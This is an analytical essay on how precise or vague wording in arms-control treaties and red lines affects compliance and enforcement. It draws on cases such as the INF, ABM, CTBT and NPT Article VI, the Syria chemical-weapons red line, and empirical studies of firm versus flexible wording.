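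According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile or publishing its evidence. In late 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729. A year later the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how he believed Russia had concealed the missile's range. He said Russia first tested it to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, but to less than 500 kilometers. Neither kind of test revealed a forbidden weapon by itself, but according to Coats, the two together gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with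 a forbidden range.

Russia acknowledged the missile after the United States named it, but denied that it could fly that far. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that a maximum-range launch in September 2017 had covered "less than 480 km". In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists and said that the missile was longer than an older model because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, arguing that displaying a canister could not show how far the missile could fly.

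The treaty's commission met about the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve it. The commission could discuss accusations but not rule on them. The right to on-site inspections had expired in 2001, before the development that Coats described, which probably began by the mid-2000s. In the last talks, Russia offered to demonstrate the missile if the United States showed that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729 and its launchers. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

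The clear rule did help the accusers. The American charge was a factual one, and NATO's defense ministers could call on Russia to "return to compliance" without first debating what compliance meant. But a government can deny a fact as easily as it can dispute a definition, especially when its rival wants to protect intelligence sources. The violation was probably not the only American motive for leaving the treaty. US officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

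### New technology

The ABM Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that two rivals would agree to stay exposed to attack because a country that could shoot down most retaliatory missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might strike first too. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

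The drafters knew that engineers might replace interceptor missiles and radars with lasers or other devices. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Under a separate statement, Agreed Statement D, the parties would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if anyone created them.

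These provisions became important in 1983, when President Reagan started a research program on missile defenses, including some in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new interpretation, which was largely the work of Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. On this "broad" reading, Article II covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972, so Article V's ban on testing did not apply to lasers in space, and Agreed Statement D restricted only their deployment. On the older, "narrow" reading, the word "currently" in Article II introduced examples, so Article V applied to all space-based systems, and Agreed Statement D added a limit on new technology at the permitted land sites.

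In the terms used earlier, the text was more ambiguous than vague. The two readings gave definite but opposite answers about whether the parties could test a laser in orbit. Grammar aside, the broad reading was hard to reconcile with the treaty's purpose, because it would have let the parties develop and test the successors to existing weapons in space even though they could not test the existing weapons there. Sofaer relied on the secret negotiating record, but Senator Sam Nunn also examined it and concluded that it did not support the broad reading. Senators also objected that the Nixon administration had explained the treaty to them differently when it asked for their consent. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its testing within the narrow one, and Congress refused to fund tests that went further. The Clinton administration formally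 returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He wanted to defend the whole country against a small attack by a state such as North Korea, and Article I prohibited a nationwide defense on either reading. The system that he then built used rocket interceptors and radars, which the drafters of 1972 had explicitly listed. New technology produced the treaty's hardest legal dispute, but the treaty ended because one party no longer wanted the limit. (Limits on training compute can also fall behind the technology, because compute is a proxy.)

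### A line too narrow to matter much

A definition can be easy to apply and still forbid very little. Protocol I of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Surgeons cannot easily find splinters of glass or plastic, so such weapons would add to victims' suffering with no obvious military benefit. The ban usually gets little credit for the same reason, since no major army was known to depend on these weapons and states gave up almost nothing. The words "primary effect" narrow the ban further. A mine with a plastic case may leave plastic in a wound, but it remains lawful under the Protocol if it injures mainly by blast.

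Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specializes in the law of war, defends narrow bans in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). She regards Protocol I as arms control "at its cleanest" because it prohibits one design feature that engineers can understand and test for, and leaves other fragmentation weapons alone. It also came before armies had adopted the weapon. Nunn contrasts this with landmines, which states restricted only after stockpiling them. The convention's members could not agree on a complete ban, so some of them negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. In 2025, several European states announced or pursued plans to leave that treaty. She recommends a similarly early ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

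Her best evidence is the convention's Protocol IV, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but allows armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Blinding lasers were an emerging capability, so the ban may have changed what armies went on to build. Protocol I is weaker evidence because armies would probably have ignored undetectable fragments anyway. Nunn also criticizes the convention's rules on incendiary weapons because they cover only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which has led to long arguments about other munitions that burn. The words "primary effect" in Protocol I could have caused similar arguments if states had wanted the weapons.

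An early ban is easier to obtain because few governments have a stake in the weapon. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence that states would obey a ban when they had more to lose by complying. Early bans are most useful when a weapon is attractive but not yet in service, as with blinding lasers.

### A comprehensive ban with an undefined term

Whereas Protocol I closely defines a small category, the CTBT bans every nuclear explosion without defining the term. The nuclear powers agreed among themselves on what the ban covers, in what people call the zero-yield understanding. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how, by 1996, they were making deals with each other on significant aspects of the treaty's scope and verification. States without nuclear weapons were left trying to influence the preamble.

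On the American interpretation, "zero yield" bans any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. It cannot literally mean that no nuclear energy is released, because plutonium releases some while it sits on a shelf. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress a small amount of plutonium and some atoms split, but the reaction dies out because each generation of splitting atoms is smaller than the last. If each generation is larger than the last, the experiment is supercritical and banned, even if it releases less energy than a few pounds of explosive.

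Physicists can therefore draw a fairly exact line, but the United States preferred to keep it out of the treaty to protect its own experiments. Enforcing the line would also have required inspections as intrusive as those for a four-pound cap. From another country, a subcritical experiment and a very weak supercritical one look the same, because neither produces a detectable seismic signal.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network of about 300 sensor stations can detect explosions much smaller than the old 150-kiloton limit. Its sensitivity falls if a state muffles a test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. On-site inspections could help clarify a suspicious event, but states cannot request them until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States, Russia and China,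 according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

Recent accusations involve both the missing definition and the limits of detection. In a 2020 report, the US State Department accused Russia of experiments that released nuclear energy and did not meet the American "zero-yield" standard. In November 2025, days after ordering the United States to test "on an equal basis", President Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary said that the planned American tests would involve no nuclear explosion. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out an explosive nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such tests. China denied it, and the head of the treaty's organization said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear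 test explosion on that date.

A definition would help with the accusation against Russia, because a very weak experiment might comply under one government's reading and not under another's. It would not settle the accusation against China. DiNanno spoke of Chinese preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, which would be nuclear explosions under any reading, so the dispute is about whether a test happened. The network's failure to detect a test is weak evidence against a small, muffled one, but the public evidence does not establish that one took place.

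### Why a long life proves little

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended without a dispute over its wording. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The parties extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

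| Treaty | Type of line | Years in force | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Number: 150 kilotons | 1990 to present (observed from 1976) | None |
| INF Treaty | Number: 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | US withdrawal over the 9M729 |
| ABM Treaty | Numbers, with a looser clause on new technology | 1972–2002 | US withdrawal to build a national defense |
| New START | Numbers: ceilings on weapons | 2011–2026 | Fixed term ran out |
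| Protocol I on fragments | Narrow ban on a design feature | 1983 to present | None |
| CTBT | Broad ban, main term undefined | Never in force | Not applicable |

By comparison, the NPT, with its vague Article VI, has been in force since 1970, and the Geneva Protocol since 1928. But the table only weakly supports a correlation between vagueness and how long a treaty lasts. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and Protocol I have precise lines and are also still in force, probably because neither now requires much of its parties.

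The comparison also has a selection problem, because governments do not choose their wording at random. Exact limits between military rivals come under strain whenever technology or relations change. Governments often settle for a vague clause because they cannot agree on a demanding one, and a state has little reason to leave a treaty that requires little of it. If Article VI had set a date for disarmament, the nuclear powers might have left by now, or never have joined. The treaty's age is therefore not a measure of how well its wording works.

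A treaty's survival also depends on how many parties it has, because one departure ends a treaty between two states. If each party has a 1 percent chance of leaving in any year, a two-party treaty has about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years, whatever its wording. A treaty with 190 parties would probably lose many members in that time and still be in force. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and the treaty continued without it.

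A treaty's end may also be weak evidence about whether its line was a good one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them specified criteria for ending the whole treaty, such as the achievement of its purpose. They mainly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early. The INF Treaty ended when a party withdrew, 28 years after it had eliminated the missiles it was written for, so its years in force don't show whether it achieved that purpose.

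A fairer test would compare different wording where the parties and the stakes are the same. The ABM Treaty comes closest among these cases, because its numbers and its clause on future technology bound the same two governments for thirty years. They had a long dispute about the clause and no comparable one about the number of interceptors, but both provisions ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

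## How wording affects each step of enforcement

A state that breaks an arms-control treaty faces consequences only if other states observe the act, classify it as a breach, agree on that finding, and respond. Vague wording mostly affects classification and agreement, and it can prevent enforcement even when nobody disputes the facts.

### From observation to response

Wording has little effect on what satellites and inspectors can see. Precise terms help somewhat, because inspectors know what to look for. But compliance with a precise line can still be impossible to monitor, as with very weak supercritical experiments under the CTBT. Conduct covered by a vague line can also be public. For example, other parties can observe how the United States has behaved under Article VI of the NPT without spying, because it publishes its budgets for new nuclear warheads and attends NPT conferences openly.

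Even when inspectors know what a state did, they still have to decide whether it breached the treaty. Suppose a treaty requires a state to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical, and inspectors watch it destroy 500. The state has plainly fallen short. If the treaty instead requires it to destroy "substantial quantities", the inspectors cannot say whether 500 tons is enough. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) gives this example and adds that a number does not help much if drafters qualify it. A treaty might say that the state "shall make efforts to" destroy 1,000 tons, or that it must destroy them unless doing so conflicts with its national security. A state that stopped at 500 tons could defend itself under either clause. The paper therefore calls wording "firm" only if it is precise, mandatory and unconditional, and "flexible" if it lacks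 any of these qualities.

One government's finding of breach does not bind the others. Vague treaty language makes it easier for an ally of the accused state to reject the finding, because the ally can accept every fact and argue for a milder reading. With clear language, it has to deny the facts or admit that it is protecting its ally. A court could settle the matter, but when the Marshall Islands asked the International Court of Justice to judge nuclear powers' disarmament efforts, the Court did not rule on the merits.

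Even close partners can disagree about where a line should be. Hymans and Gratias compare two red lines for Iran. President Obama's was "no Iranian nuclear weapon", while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, insisted on "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu implicitly equated a bomb with a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is nuclear inspectors' term for roughly the amount that one bomb might require. If Iran had accumulated that much uranium without building a weapon, the two governments could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line.

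Wording has the least influence on how governments respond to a violation. Precise wording prevents them from using ambiguity as an excuse for doing nothing, but they usually have other excuses. In 1984 President Reagan told Pakistan's leader not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, an exact and measurable limit. American officials later concluded that Pakistan had exceeded it, but the United States continued its aid until 1990, largely because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

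### A worked example

To see how the steps combine, suppose a precise line covers half of all harmful acts and a vague one covers 95 percent. Suppose also that other states are equally likely to observe an act under either line, and equally likely to agree to respond once they have classified it as a breach.

| | Precise line | Vague line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful acts that the line covers | 0.5 | 0.95 |
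| Chance that other states observe the act | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that they classify it as a breach | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that they agree to respond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a response to a harmful act | 0.18 | 0.152 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. The precise line does slightly better, even though it misses half of the harmful acts. The vague line does better if the precise line's coverage falls below about 42 percent, because 0.42 × 0.9 roughly equals 0.95 × 0.4.

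Better inspection would raise the chance of a response under both lines in the same proportion, so it would not change which line performs better. Even if inspectors saw everything, the chance under the vague line would rise only to 0.19. Better classification would help much more, raising that chance to 0.342 if a trusted body could identify breaches of the vague line as reliably as breaches of the precise one.

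The example assumes that states are equally likely to agree on a response under either line. This favors the vague line, because vague wording probably makes states less likely to agree on a response as well as on a classification. If the chance of agreeing on a response were 0.4 under the vague line, the result would fall to about 0.12, and the precise line would be better as long as it covered more than 34 percent of harmful acts. The example also assumes that the precise line's coverage stays fixed. This favors the precise line, because its coverage may shrink after states sign the treaty, since they can move their harmful activity to whatever the text leaves out. Finally, the example ignores mistaken accusations and any acts that the line deters.

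### Firm and flexible wording in one agreement

Governments tend to use firm wording for promises that require little of them, so it is hard to show that the wording itself changes what they do. To avoid this problem, Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991, whose drafters had not used firmer wording for easier promises. The Principles call on every country to create a national human rights institution, an independent agency that may investigate complaints or advise on laws.

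The Principles came out of a three-day workshop that few people had expected to produce a document. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, but few represented governments. Participants from the national agencies of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the workshop adopted it on the last day without debate. Because the drafters knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints, they made some typical features of those offices optional and left out others. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged in December 1993, so governments had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked.

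Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards, such as the power to compel testimony, each of 107 countries gave its institution. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly and nine flexibly, and omit the other five. To check whether the firmly recommended safeguards were simply easier to adopt, they looked at institutions that existed before the workshop, which already had an average of 63 percent of the firm safeguards and 64 percent of the flexible ones. Experts later rated the two groups as almost equally difficult to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. The omitted safeguards are a less reliable comparison, because they were rarer before the workshop and the experts thought them somewhat easier to implement.

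Among countries that founded their institutions after the workshop, the estimated chance of adopting a safeguard was 55 percent if the Principles omitted it and 74 percent if they firmly recommended it. The difference was much larger for authoritarian states, at 42 percent versus 81 percent. Recommending a safeguard flexibly had no measurable advantage over omitting it.

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions from before and after the workshop:

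| Countries | Firm: before | Firm: after | Flexible: before | Flexible: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

The last row suggests that authoritarian governments did more of what the Principles firmly required and compensated by doing less of the rest. If so, flexible wording was counterproductive in those countries. This result is more tentative than the comparison within the later group, because the earlier and later institutions belong to different countries and only 30 of the countries in the analysis were authoritarian.

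Chile, by then a democracy, shows how a government can use flexible wording to defend its choices. Its human rights institution, founded in 2009, cannot receive complaints from individuals. A minister defended this by pointing out that the Paris Principles did not treat that power as indispensable. The UN human rights representative for the region objected that every other such institution in Latin America had it. Chile did adopt several firm recommendations that were rarely followed in the region, including seats for civil society.

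### Whether the result carries over to arms control

Linos and Pegram expect their result on firm wording to hold elsewhere, because the Paris Principles were a hard case. The Principles are not binding, and a government that protects human rights gets nothing in return from other governments. Arms-control treaties are binding, and if a state breaks one, its rivals may stop complying too. Linos and Pegram are less confident that flexible wording would do as badly in a treaty that governments had negotiated carefully themselves.

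The study has other limitations. The Principles mainly use "shall" for firm recommendations and "may" for flexible ones, so the study is better evidence about optional duties than about vague ones. Article VI of the NPT, by contrast, is vague but mandatory. The safeguards are also provisions in legal documents that anyone can read, whereas states can hide weapons. Finally, a network of national institutions gave "A" grades to members that had all the firmly recommended features. Linos and Pegram suspect that these grades helped the features spread, so firm wording may have less effect where nobody grades the results.

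Linos and Pegram predict that when an arms-control agreement mixes firm and flexible terms, states with many hostile neighbors would concentrate on the firm ones and perhaps disarm less in other ways. They did not test this, but the incentive is plausible. A state that has met an exact ceiling on missiles can present itself as compliant while it expands forces that the treaty covers only with a general promise.

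### Vagueness and ratification

Firm terms may also keep states out of an agreement. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created human rights institutions sooner if the Principles had been more flexible. In *Agree to Disagree?* (2020), Kassab and Zaki studied the same problem in five environmental agreements, using country data from 1980 to 2018.

They scored each agreement from 0 to 2 on six criteria: how exactly it specifies the controlled substances and timetable, whether it sets numerical targets, how clear its implementation mechanism is, how it handles reporting and review, what sanctions it provides, and what incentives it gives developing countries. Adding their scores gives the following totals out of 12:

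| Agreement | Total |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | 4 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | 10 |
| UN climate convention (1992) | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 10 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 5 |

Kassab and Zaki found that countries were less likely to ratify vague agreements. They argue that this is because countries join partly to raise standards in other countries, which a vague agreement does not do. In their theoretical model, though, precise terms attract more parties when most countries have strong institutions but can drive parties away when many have weak ones.

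They also found, in their fullest analysis, that each one-unit increase in a country's vagueness score went with about 3 percent more carbon dioxide emissions. When they left out their measure of institutional differences, they had about twice as many observations, but the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

These results deserve little weight. The index mixes wording with sanctions, financial aid and monitoring, so a text with exact terms but no penalties would score lower on "precision". More seriously, Kassab and Zaki calculated each country's vagueness score from the agreements it had ratified, then used that score to explain ratification. One of their models accounts for almost 99 percent of the variation in whether countries ratified any of the agreements, probably because the score is partly derived from the outcome. Their published list of countries also includes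 regions, such as "North America" and "South Asia". Carbon dioxide is a poor measure of success for the two ozone agreements, which deal with other gases. The study does not show that vague arms-control treaties attract fewer parties, and the NPT, which has nearly universal membership, is a counterexample.

### How states get around red lines

An opponent who studies a red line will look for ways to gain something without triggering a response. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one state tries to make a gain by fait accompli and its adversary sets red lines to prevent this. A fait accompli means taking the gain at once and leaving the adversary to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. In the Berlin blockade of 1948, for example, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin without firing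 on Western troops, and the Western powers flew supplies in over the blockade, so each side left the other to decide whether to shoot first.

Altman identifies four weaknesses that invite such moves. A red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, and each weakness disrupts enforcement differently. He and the political scientist Nicholas Miller later applied the idea to nuclear proliferation.

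Because an arbitrary line marks no natural boundary, a state can exceed it slightly and expect others to consider the excess too small to punish. In November 2016 nuclear inspectors reported that Iran's stock of heavy water (a material used in some reactors) had again exceeded the limit in its 2015 nuclear deal, this time by a fraction of 1 percent. The breach was easy to establish, but few governments would have abandoned the deal over it.

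Vague wording makes it harder to tell whether an act is a breach. In the 1960s Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In talks in November 1968, its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a state had not introduced a weapon it had neither tested nor announced, a reading that would let Israel build a bomb without breaking its promise.

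If a line is incomplete, a state can reach the forbidden goal by a permitted route. A bomb can use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a ban on extracting plutonium leaves the uranium route open. If a line is unverifiable, the problem is observing violations. Centrifuge plants for enriching uranium can be small and hard to detect, so even a precise ban on them may have little effect on a government that is prepared to cheat.

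A red line can be imprecise, arbitrary or incomplete, but only imprecision comes from vague wording. Adding a number can make the line precise but also more arbitrary or incomplete, so drafters cannot fix every weakness this way.

Altman's evidence includes all the land grabs by fait accompli that he could identify since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. This fits his theory, but states also seize such places because both sides sincerely believe they own them. A stronger test would measure how often states leave comparable gray areas alone.

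Clear wording may not be enough to stop a fait accompli. In slides on the subject, NSI (2018), an American research company, calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". It often prefers tripwires, which are forces placed so that an adversary cannot advance without attacking them, as in West Berlin. NSI also warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb focused too much on where to set the red line, much as Cold War debates about treaty loopholes neglected what the Soviet Union wanted. A loophole matters less if the other government does not want to use it. Still, drafters often have to choose the wording before they know what a rival wants, and the rival's aims can change while the treaty is in force.

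### The American red line on Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama warned the Syrian government that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculus. Although this was a unilateral threat rather than a treaty, it is a useful test of Altman's account because other governments had to observe, classify and respond to what Syria did.

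Many governments already treated chemical weapons as a special category, so the line was not entirely arbitrary. Its main weakness was imprecision, because nobody could say how many weapons made "a whole bunch". It also did not cover the conventional shells and bombs that killed most of the war's victims, and small attacks in a war zone were hard to verify.

Reports of small attacks accumulated over the following months. In April 2013 the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it expressed high confidence in this assessment, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised more support for the opposition. Altman's theory predicts this pattern, in which a state acts in the uncertain area and its adversary responds weakly. The pattern does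 not prove that Syria's leaders were exploiting the wording, because they may have used small amounts for military reasons, without thinking about how many attacks the phrase allowed.

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs killed 1,429 people by the American government's count, though other estimates were much lower. An attack of this size crossed Obama's red line on any reasonable reading. Enforcement stalled because governments disagreed about who was responsible and doubted that a strike would do more good than harm, not because the line was imprecise. UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Russia backed Syria's denials. The British House of Commons voted against military action on 29 August, and two days later Obama asked Congress to authorize a strike, which it never did.

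The threat still led to concessions. A state that has just crossed a red line often fears retaliation, so its adversary can offer restraint in exchange for concessions. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 it had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared to the treaty's inspectorate. This was probably more than air strikes could have destroyed. But the plan was only a partial success, since Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine and, in April 2017, again with sarin. President Trump responded to the sarin attack by ordering a missile strike on a Syrian air base.

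### Vagueness as a deterrent

Whether a vague line keeps a state further back, as some drafters hope, depends on how much the state has to lose. Suppose a state gains 1 from each unit of a dangerous activity up to 120 units and nothing from any more, and loses *L* if it crosses the line. If the line is precisely at 100, the state gains at most 20 by crossing it, so it stops at 100 whenever *L* is greater than 20.

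Now suppose that the state knows only that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 120. If it chooses a level *x* in that range, its expected gain is

*x* − *L*(*x* − 80)/40

Each extra unit adds 1 to its gain and *L*/40 to its expected penalty. It therefore stops at 80 if *L* is greater than 40, and otherwise goes to 120.

| Penalty | Precise line at 100 | Vague line between 80 and 120 |
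|---|---|---|
| 50 | Stops at 100 | Stops at 80 |
| 30 | Stops at 100 | Goes to 120 |
| 10 | Goes to 120 | Goes to 120 |

The vague line produces more restraint than a precise one when the penalty is heavy, but less when the penalty is moderate, because the state is then willing to gamble that the line is further away. The state's restraint depends on the penalty it expects. If vague wording makes other governments less likely to respond, that expected penalty falls and the vague line deters less.

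Authoritarian governments under the Paris Principles behaved like the less cautious states in this example, ignoring flexible recommendations. But they risked little more than a poor grade. A state that fears invasion might read a vague limit much more carefully, so these governments' behavior is weak evidence about how states respond to such threats.

Vague lines have two further problems as deterrents. First, a red line implies that a state will escape punishment if it stays behind the line, so a state that cannot tell what is safe gains less from holding back. Second, each small step that goes unpunished is evidence that the line lies further on, so the state may become less uncertain and lose its initial caution after a few tests.

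Governments can avoid some of these problems by stating clearly what they forbid while staying vague about the consequences. Data that Morgan, Bapat and Krustev compiled on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000 tentatively support this approach. About 74 percent of sanctions threats were specific about what the target had to do, and these succeeded more often than the others. Only 47 percent were specific about the consequences. Governments may be more specific when they make easier demands, so the wording may not have caused their higher success rate. The North Atlantic Treaty also has a fairly clear trigger, an armed attack on a member in Europe or North America, but it requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

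## "Good faith" in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VI of the NPT is only one sentence long, and some parts of that sentence are much clearer than others.

### What the text requires

Article VI binds "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", including those without nuclear weapons. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" relating to nuclear disarmament and to ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". Each also undertakes to pursue negotiations on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces too.

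The verb "pursue" points to an obligation of conduct, since the text does not mention finishing the negotiations. Under Article III, by contrast, states without nuclear weapons "shall conclude" inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The phrase "effective measures" leaves the most room for interpretation. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament* (Hayashi 2020) notes that the treaty gives no details of these measures in Article VI or anywhere else. *Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND)* (Evans 2020) compares several lawyers' interpretations. Daniel Joyner, whose book on the NPT Wulf reviewed, points out that Article VI mentions a treaty only in connection with general disarmament. He infers that states may pursue nuclear disarmament by other means, including unilateral cuts. But he counts a measure only if it belongs to a program whose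 stated aim is to eliminate nuclear weapons. In his view, ordinary arms control does not count because it only limits weapons that a state intends to keep.

Marco Roscini, another international lawyer, counts an arms-control agreement as an effective measure if it is the first step in a good-faith process towards disarmament. Evans finds this more persuasive. However, it means that one treaty could satisfy Article VI while an identical one does not, depending on why their parties signed them.

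The word "effective" does exclude some measures. David Koplow, an American law professor, argued that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was too permissive to count as effective, which fits the story of how its 150-kiloton limit was chosen. Nobody yet knows what a new initiative will achieve, so Evans asks only whether it has the potential to be effective.

Article VI is also ambiguous about how its goals relate. Scheinman's *Disarmament* reports that the nuclear powers regarded eliminating their arsenals as dependent on general and complete disarmament, while most other parties regarded it as unconditional. The preamble partly supports the nuclear powers' reading, because it describes nuclear arsenals being eliminated "pursuant to" a treaty on general disarmament. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately and does not postpone it until states have agreed to give up their other weapons.

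### How the drafters arrived at the wording

The negotiators considered more demanding versions of Article VI and rejected them. Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) gives a detailed account. Ford was an American diplomat when he wrote it, partly to defend his government's record. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticizes that record in *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* but describes the main events in much the same way.

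In 1965 the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva was discussing a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Sweden and others wanted to link it to disarmament by the states that already had such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, arguing that the link would endanger both the treaty and disarmament. The Soviet ambassador did not want the treaty to depend on solving "a whole series of other complex problems". The United States instead suggested periodic reviews where dissatisfied parties could complain.

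The non-nuclear states disagreed about whether the treaty itself should require steps toward disarmament. In September 1965 the committee's eight non-aligned members asked for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. The words "or followed by" allowed those steps to come later, outside the treaty. India's ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, explained that the eight were not asking for disarmament as part of the treaty. Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) and Burma asked for an article requiring particular steps but did not get one.

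According to Sagan, some non-aligned governments proposed that the NPT should not enter into force until states had ratified a comprehensive test ban. The CTBT didn't open for signature until 1996, so that condition would have delayed the NPT by at least 25 years.

In 1967 Canada suggested that the nuclear powers declare their intention to disarm, and the two superpowers put such a declaration in the preamble of their draft. Most of the committee's non-nuclear members wanted more. Mexico then proposed an article under which the parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards specific objectives. The superpowers kept Mexico's phrase but replaced its objectives with the general goals from the preamble. The article appeared in their draft of January 1968, and the committee settled its final wording on 11 March. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that the article "does not require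 us to achieve any disarmament agreement", because nobody could predict the results of negotiations.

This history is strong evidence that Article VI does not require any particular measure, because states proposed specific measures and the superpowers kept them out of the text. It is weaker evidence about how hard a state must try, since a government can refuse to commit to specific measures and still promise a serious effort. Smith's statement shows how one government understood the text, but other parties may have expected more when they accepted it.

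### Good faith in other negotiations

Courts and arbitrators have applied the duty to negotiate in good faith to disputes about seabeds, rivers, debts and names. The best-known statement of the duty comes from the International Court of Justice in its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, which concerned the division of the seabed between West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. The Court told the three governments to negotiate "with a view to arriving at an agreement" and not merely as a formality. It added that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its position without contemplating any change to it. A state may therefore defend its position for a long time, but it must be willing to consider others.

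Arbitrators have given examples of what violates the duty to negotiate in good faith. In the Lake Lanoux case of 1957, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water that flowed into Spain. The tribunal said that breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally or disregarding agreed procedures could breach the duty. But it ruled that France could proceed without Spain's consent. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* cites a 1972 tribunal on German debts, which described a duty to make every effort to compromise, even if this meant abandoning positions that a party had previously held inflexibly. That tribunal too found no duty to reach an agreement.

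In 2011 the Court considered an accusation of bad faith. Greece and the country now called North Macedonia had promised in 1995 to negotiate over that country's name. Greece had also promised not to block the country from joining international organizations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it opposed the country's admission to NATO. When North Macedonia sued, Greece argued that North Macedonia had negotiated in bad faith. The Court found that Greece had not proved this. Years of talks had produced no agreement, but the judges said they could not measure good faith by the result, and the record showed both governments had been somewhat open to names other than their preferred ones.

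The Court's 2018 judgment in Bolivia v. Chile concerns the earlier question of whether a duty to negotiate exists at all. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the Court to rule that Chile had to negotiate about giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that Chile had never bound itself to do so, despite more than a century of exchanges. Governments often say they are willing to negotiate without accepting a legal duty to do so. Article VI clearly creates a duty because it is part of a ratified treaty and uses the verb "undertakes".

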